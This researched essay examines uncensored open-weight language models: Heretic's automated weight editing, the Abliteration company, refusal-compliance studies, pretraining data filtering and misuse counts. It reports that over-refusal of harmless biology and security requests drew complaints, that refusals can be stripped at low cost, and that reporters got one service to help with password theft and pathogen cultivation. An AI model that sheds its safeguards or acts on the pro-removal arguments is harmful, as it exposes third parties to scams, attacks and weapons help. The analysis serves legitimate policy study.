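Making an uncensored model took some expertise until late 2025, when the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates weight editing. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that this had been a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. By November 2025, Heretic accounted for more than half of the new uncensored models that 10a Labs found. At least one prolific developer has relied on Hartford's method, filtering refusals, since January 2024, but it is no longer the usual way to make an uncensored model.

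Weidmann starts with an argument similar to Hartford's. He told NPR that an AI model processes and retrieves information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use models because models are tools. He also objects that "there's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", meaning the big AI companies, and says this creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in."

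Weidmann also makes an argument that Hartford's essay lacks. "There's too much power in AI," he said. He thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". A government or an AI company can presumably use its own models without the refusals that public users face, so refusals restrict only those who are already weaker. Weidmann is therefore working to keep Heretic available even if sites like Hugging Face take down the models people make with it.

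Weidmann thinks the whole point is that other people should have the altered models too, which is a reason to publish them that Hartford's ownership argument lacked.

Weidmann's two claims are in tension. If a model is only a kind of search engine, a few refusals won't permanently keep anyone out of power, since people can look things up elsewhere. If unrestricted models are powerful enough to entrench the social order permanently, it also matters a great deal which criminals have them. Weidmann could reply that spreading a dangerous power widely is still safer than leaving it with a few companies and governments. That may be true of surveillance or propaganda, where many people with modest tools can resist a few with strong ones. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, where one attacker can do enormous damage that other people with the same model can't easily undo.

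Removing refusals also leaves most of the inequality between users and AI companies in place. The International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites, puts open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. An uncensored open model gives its owner fuller use of a weaker system, but the companies still have better models and far more computers to run them on.

### Abliteration's commercial service

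By 2026 removing refusals had become a business. The startup Abliteration, founded in 2025, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The company says its version of GLM-5.3 will perform hacking, simulated attacks and tests of AI agents that other models refuse. Wright suggests that the company is targeting developers who find mainstream safeguards too sensitive. Many of Anthropic's customers had complained in June that its Fable 5 model refused harmless requests about biology and cybersecurity. At least some of this demand is legitimate, because security staff sometimes need to write an attack to test a defense.

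The launch alarmed some observers. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called it a "nightmare scenario" that would create a gray market in altered models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation".

In October the company released a cheaper model for "product owners and defenders", based on one by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wright (2026) points out in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that the timing was poor. That week researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about seven in ten websites, and site owners were racing to fix them before attackers got in. Both attackers and defenders could now use a cheap model that writes attacks.

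Despite its slogan, Abliteration refuses some requests. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. But TechCrunch's reporters got its AI to write code for stealing passwords from Chrome and to help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might have a use for the password code, but nobody needs to cultivate a pathogen to defend a website. The company already blocks two subjects, so it could presumably try to block help with pathogens too.

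## The safety critics' case and the evidence on the points in dispute

Hartford holds users responsible for what they do with his models, but critics point to the people those users might harm. Someone who gets a scam call written with an uncensored model never agreed to anything and may never find out who was behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public, and that developers can't make users install a fix if they find a flaw. It is also harder for developers to monitor how people use an open-weight model, and unclear who should be held responsible if someone alters it for a harmful purpose.

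Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries most about how these models talk to people. In NPR's story on models that never say "no", Hunter described altered models with a "bubbly persona" that respond to a bomb plan with "Oh, what a great idea". Hunter fears this could lead someone with no other social connection down a darker path. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article about research by the organization Tech Against Terrorism, adds that a model can help someone overcome their doubts even if it won't explain how to make a weapon, and that small nudges add up over a long conversation. Hartford complained about models that argue with their owners, but other people have good reason to want a model to argue with an owner who is planning an attack.

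According to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of an MSNBC article, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, warned in July 2023 that an uncensored chatbot was easy to retrain to tell a particular story, so there could be billions of lies a day where there had been thousands. The figure was a guess about what was possible. Removing refusals probably contributes little to that increase, since a false news story often looks like an ordinary writing task, and a propagandist in Marcus's scenario retrains the model anyway.

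Much of this criticism applies to open weights in general. After Meta's LLaMA leaked, nobody could monitor or recall it, whether or not Hartford altered it. Several of the critics also value open models. Bengio and colleagues mention people who adapt them to minority languages or use them to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and *Guardrails Under Test* explicitly says it is not a case against publishing weights. The narrower charge against Hartford is that he published compliant models ready to run, which made them available to people who would never have altered a model themselves.

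### Do removable refusals protect anyone?

Anyone can now remove the refusals from an open-weight model at little cost. The refusals may still do some good, because many people won't bother to remove them. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, but worry about the highly motivated few. Someone who asks for something terrible in a bad moment may also give up when the model refuses.

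Some evidence suggests that small obstacles matter. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the company 10a Labs counted programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use uncensored models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic made altered models much more plentiful, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, free software that lets people download and run a model with one command. Saving a few steps shouldn't make much difference to people determined enough to overcome any obstacle. This is only a correlation, though, and most programmers are not attackers.

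Refusals also make a large difference to what a model will answer while they are in place. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reported that altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests and unaltered ones with 18.8%. The journal version (2025) revised the figures a month later to 80.0% and 19.2%. It used 50 prompts, 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300, its judgments of whether a model had complied almost always matched Sokhansanj's.

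Some of the 50 prompts tested Chinese rules on matters such as social stability, and not everyone would call those prompts unsafe. But compliance with harmful instructions, a category that includes phishing scripts, rose from about zero to more than 75%.

Defenders of uncensored models can reply that refusals mostly burden honest people, because a novelist gives up while an attacker lies about the purpose or downloads another model. Tech Against Terrorism's tests give this reply some support. The organization graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. The models complied 17% of the time when the prompt included a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the same request was framed as research.

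An obvious lie got past many refusals but failed more often than it worked. The sample's two models without safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. However, each prompt was tried only once, and a real attacker could keep rewording it.

Data on what people do after a refusal would settle much of this dispute. A company that hosts both ordinary and uncensored models could study, with its users' permission, how many of them give up, reword the request or switch models. If nearly everyone with a harmful purpose switches, refusals in downloadable models protect very few people.

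### Does the model add anything?

Hartford told 404 Media that the information was already in the base model. He is largely right about where the knowledge comes from, since deleting refusals didn't add any knowledge of chemistry to LLaMA. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that further training rarely changes what a model can do and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

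A person can't use information that a model contains but refuses to provide. The more useful question is what someone can do with the uncensored model that they couldn't do without it. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk to society that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

The answer depends on the comparison. WizardLM-Uncensored added mostly convenience to a world that already had search engines and a leaked LLaMA, but it added more compared with a world where every chatbot refuses. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound. If each release raises the risk by 2% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but thirty-five of them double the risk. Each new publisher can also cite the last uncensored model as proof that theirs adds almost nothing.

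In 2023 there was a good case that the marginal risk was small. The persecution plan that a 7-billion-parameter Dolphin model gave 404 Media's reporter amounted to some ideas about which government agencies would have to cooperate, and nobody needs a chatbot to come up with those.

The same reasoning is less reliable in 2026. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so some may now be reaching the capability of those 2025 models.

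Newer models can also carry out work that earlier ones could only describe. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The argument that the information is already online doesn't answer this concern, because a search engine doesn't carry out the attack. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large to run on a home computer, but a company could host it for anyone with an account.

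Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure directly how much the models add to what is already public. For each prompt, it ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material.

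That is a reason for concern, but one such answer is an easy threshold to meet, and all but two of the models still had their safety training. Nor does a better written answer have to be one the reader could use. The article accepts most of the skeptics' argument that AI has so far made terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. It replies that terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and private, which describes a stripped model well. That explains why they might adopt one but doesn't show how much it would help them.

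A trial with people would be much better evidence. Researchers could give novices a harmless task that needs similar skills and split them into three groups: one using only the web, one also using an ordinary chatbot, and one also using an uncensored chatbot. If the last group did no better than the others, Hartford's critics would have to drop much of this argument.

### Models that never learned the dangerous material

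A developer can make Hartford's claim about the base model false by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining, the first round of training. O'Brien and colleagues left out text related to biological threats when they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each about the size of Hartford's smallest WizardLM.

O'Brien and colleagues, much like Hartford, began by searching for listed terms. But instead of deleting every match, one version of their filter sent some of the matching documents to a small classifier, which judged whether the whole document was a concern. The strictest version skipped this check and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, presumably including many about ordinary biology.

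The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests but had little knowledge of the biology filtered out of their training data. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of the missing kind of text. Several hundred steps are typically enough to undo defenses added after pretraining. If someone removed the refusals from a model like this, it would probably answer questions about the subject, but poorly.

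Rathi and Radford later refined the approach by filtering individual tokens, so they can keep the rest of a useful document. According to *DETER* (2026), which studies a way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, token filtering keeps more of the wanted knowledge and works better as models grow.

Filtering has two large gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested survived retraining combined with such information. Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It might therefore keep a model from helping with a pathogen, but it offers little protection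 against harassment, scams or the cheerful encouragement that worries Hunter, because these require only ordinary language and a compliant model.

Hartford would probably object to the filtering too. He writes in his essay that "the knowledge itself is not illegal", and a biologist with a good reason to ask would lose access to it along with everyone else. Bengio and colleagues also warn that filtering may remove some of a model's useful abilities. Still, filtering fits the ownership argument better than refusals do. It doesn't make the model refuse its owner's requests, and the owner can supply the missing knowledge with a textbook or pay for a lot of retraining.

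### Do people misuse the models?

10a Labs has the broadest count of what people build with uncensored models. It searched Hugging Face and GitHub for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 original uncensored models and 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to one. Dolphin models power 499 of the applications, or 30%. Of all 1,643 applications, 10a Labs classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud, or for content that exploits the missing safeguards.

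The 25% figure is uncertain because an AI classifier sorted the results in a single pass and no human checked its accuracy. The study labelled the other 75% "ambiguous", meaning the software had both legitimate and harmful uses, so it counted no application as simply harmless, even though 16% were for processing documents. The applications averaged about seven stars each (GitHub's equivalent of likes), which suggests that few people had noticed most of them. The study counts code, so it can't show how many people used the malicious programs or whether the programs harmed anyone.

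It also gives no malicious share for Dolphin. At the average rate, about 125 Dolphin applications would be malicious. The published totals allow any number up to 411, and the true number is more than zero, because 10a Labs describes one person who built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model. 10a Labs attributes Dolphin's popularity mainly to Ollama, which offers it by default, so Dolphin's 30% share doesn't mean that people chose it for its lack of refusals.

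Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 11,598 uncensored models by tracing which models and datasets derived from ones they had already labeled. They also found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub projects that use such models, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. Experienced forum members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots.

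The forum listings are more direct evidence of criminal interest than anything in the 10a Labs count, but there are only 32 of them. The larger totals depend on broad definitions. Lin and colleagues count any model without safeguards as uncensored, including Mistral's unmodified base model, which alone had over 19 million downloads. They also treat erotic roleplay as a cybercriminal activity. Much of it is legal between adults, but some of what they found involved sexual material about children, which is a serious harm.

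Sokhansanj's journal article counts 43 million downloads of altered models, but one person can download the same model many times. Reports of individual cases are sparse and hard to check. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and connects them to more than 70 deaths. That list covers at least 11 AI tools, and people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots that do refuse, so uncensored models can't account for all of these cases.

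The models also have legitimate users, which fits Weidmann's view of them as tools. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says police could use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks. The small number of documented victims after three years of uncensored models also supports the defenders' case, but it is weak evidence of safety because people run the models privately and court cases appear months or years after the crime.

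Police who seize a computer in a fraud, harassment or terrorism case could record which models are on it and what its owner asked them. Enough such records would show whether criminals seek out uncensored models or mostly use whatever chatbot is popular.

### Can anyone take a release back?

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies on Hugging Face for each original uncensored model, most of them made by volunteers like TheBloke. One producer's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, so many other models must have had few or none. A little-known model with no copies could well disappear when its maker deletes it.

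After 10a Labs had collected its data, the profile and models of the second-largest redistributor disappeared from Hugging Face. The account had published 936 compressed copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs says that these models "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but gives no count of the surviving copies. The claim is plausible, at least for popular models, because Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other platforms.

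Removing a model from the main sites can still have some effect. Bengio and colleagues think it is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined ones can find another copy. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. If Hugging Face acted against those accounts, or Ollama stopped offering Dolphin by default, fewer people would come across an uncensored model. These measures would also affect novelists and security researchers.

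Permanence matters more for more capable models. People may still be able to download WizardLM-7B-Uncensored in ten years, but its abilities were modest even in 2023. A permanent copy of a model that can carry out most of a cyberattack is much more worrying, and its publisher has to judge the danger before release because it cannot recall the model afterward.

Some defenders see the permanence of open weights as an advantage. *Guardrails Under Test* cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as a closed model that its maker can withdraw when a government has security concerns. Critics of open weights see that ability as a safeguard, but Weidmann would presumably see it as the concentration of power he is trying to prevent. Users who depend on a model also have an ordinary reason to want a copy that nobody can take away.

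Data could settle whether takedowns work, but it won't settle the disagreement about power. Researchers could list the 936 missing files, search for identical copies on other sites after a month, six months and a year, and compare the copies' downloads with those of the originals before the account disappeared.
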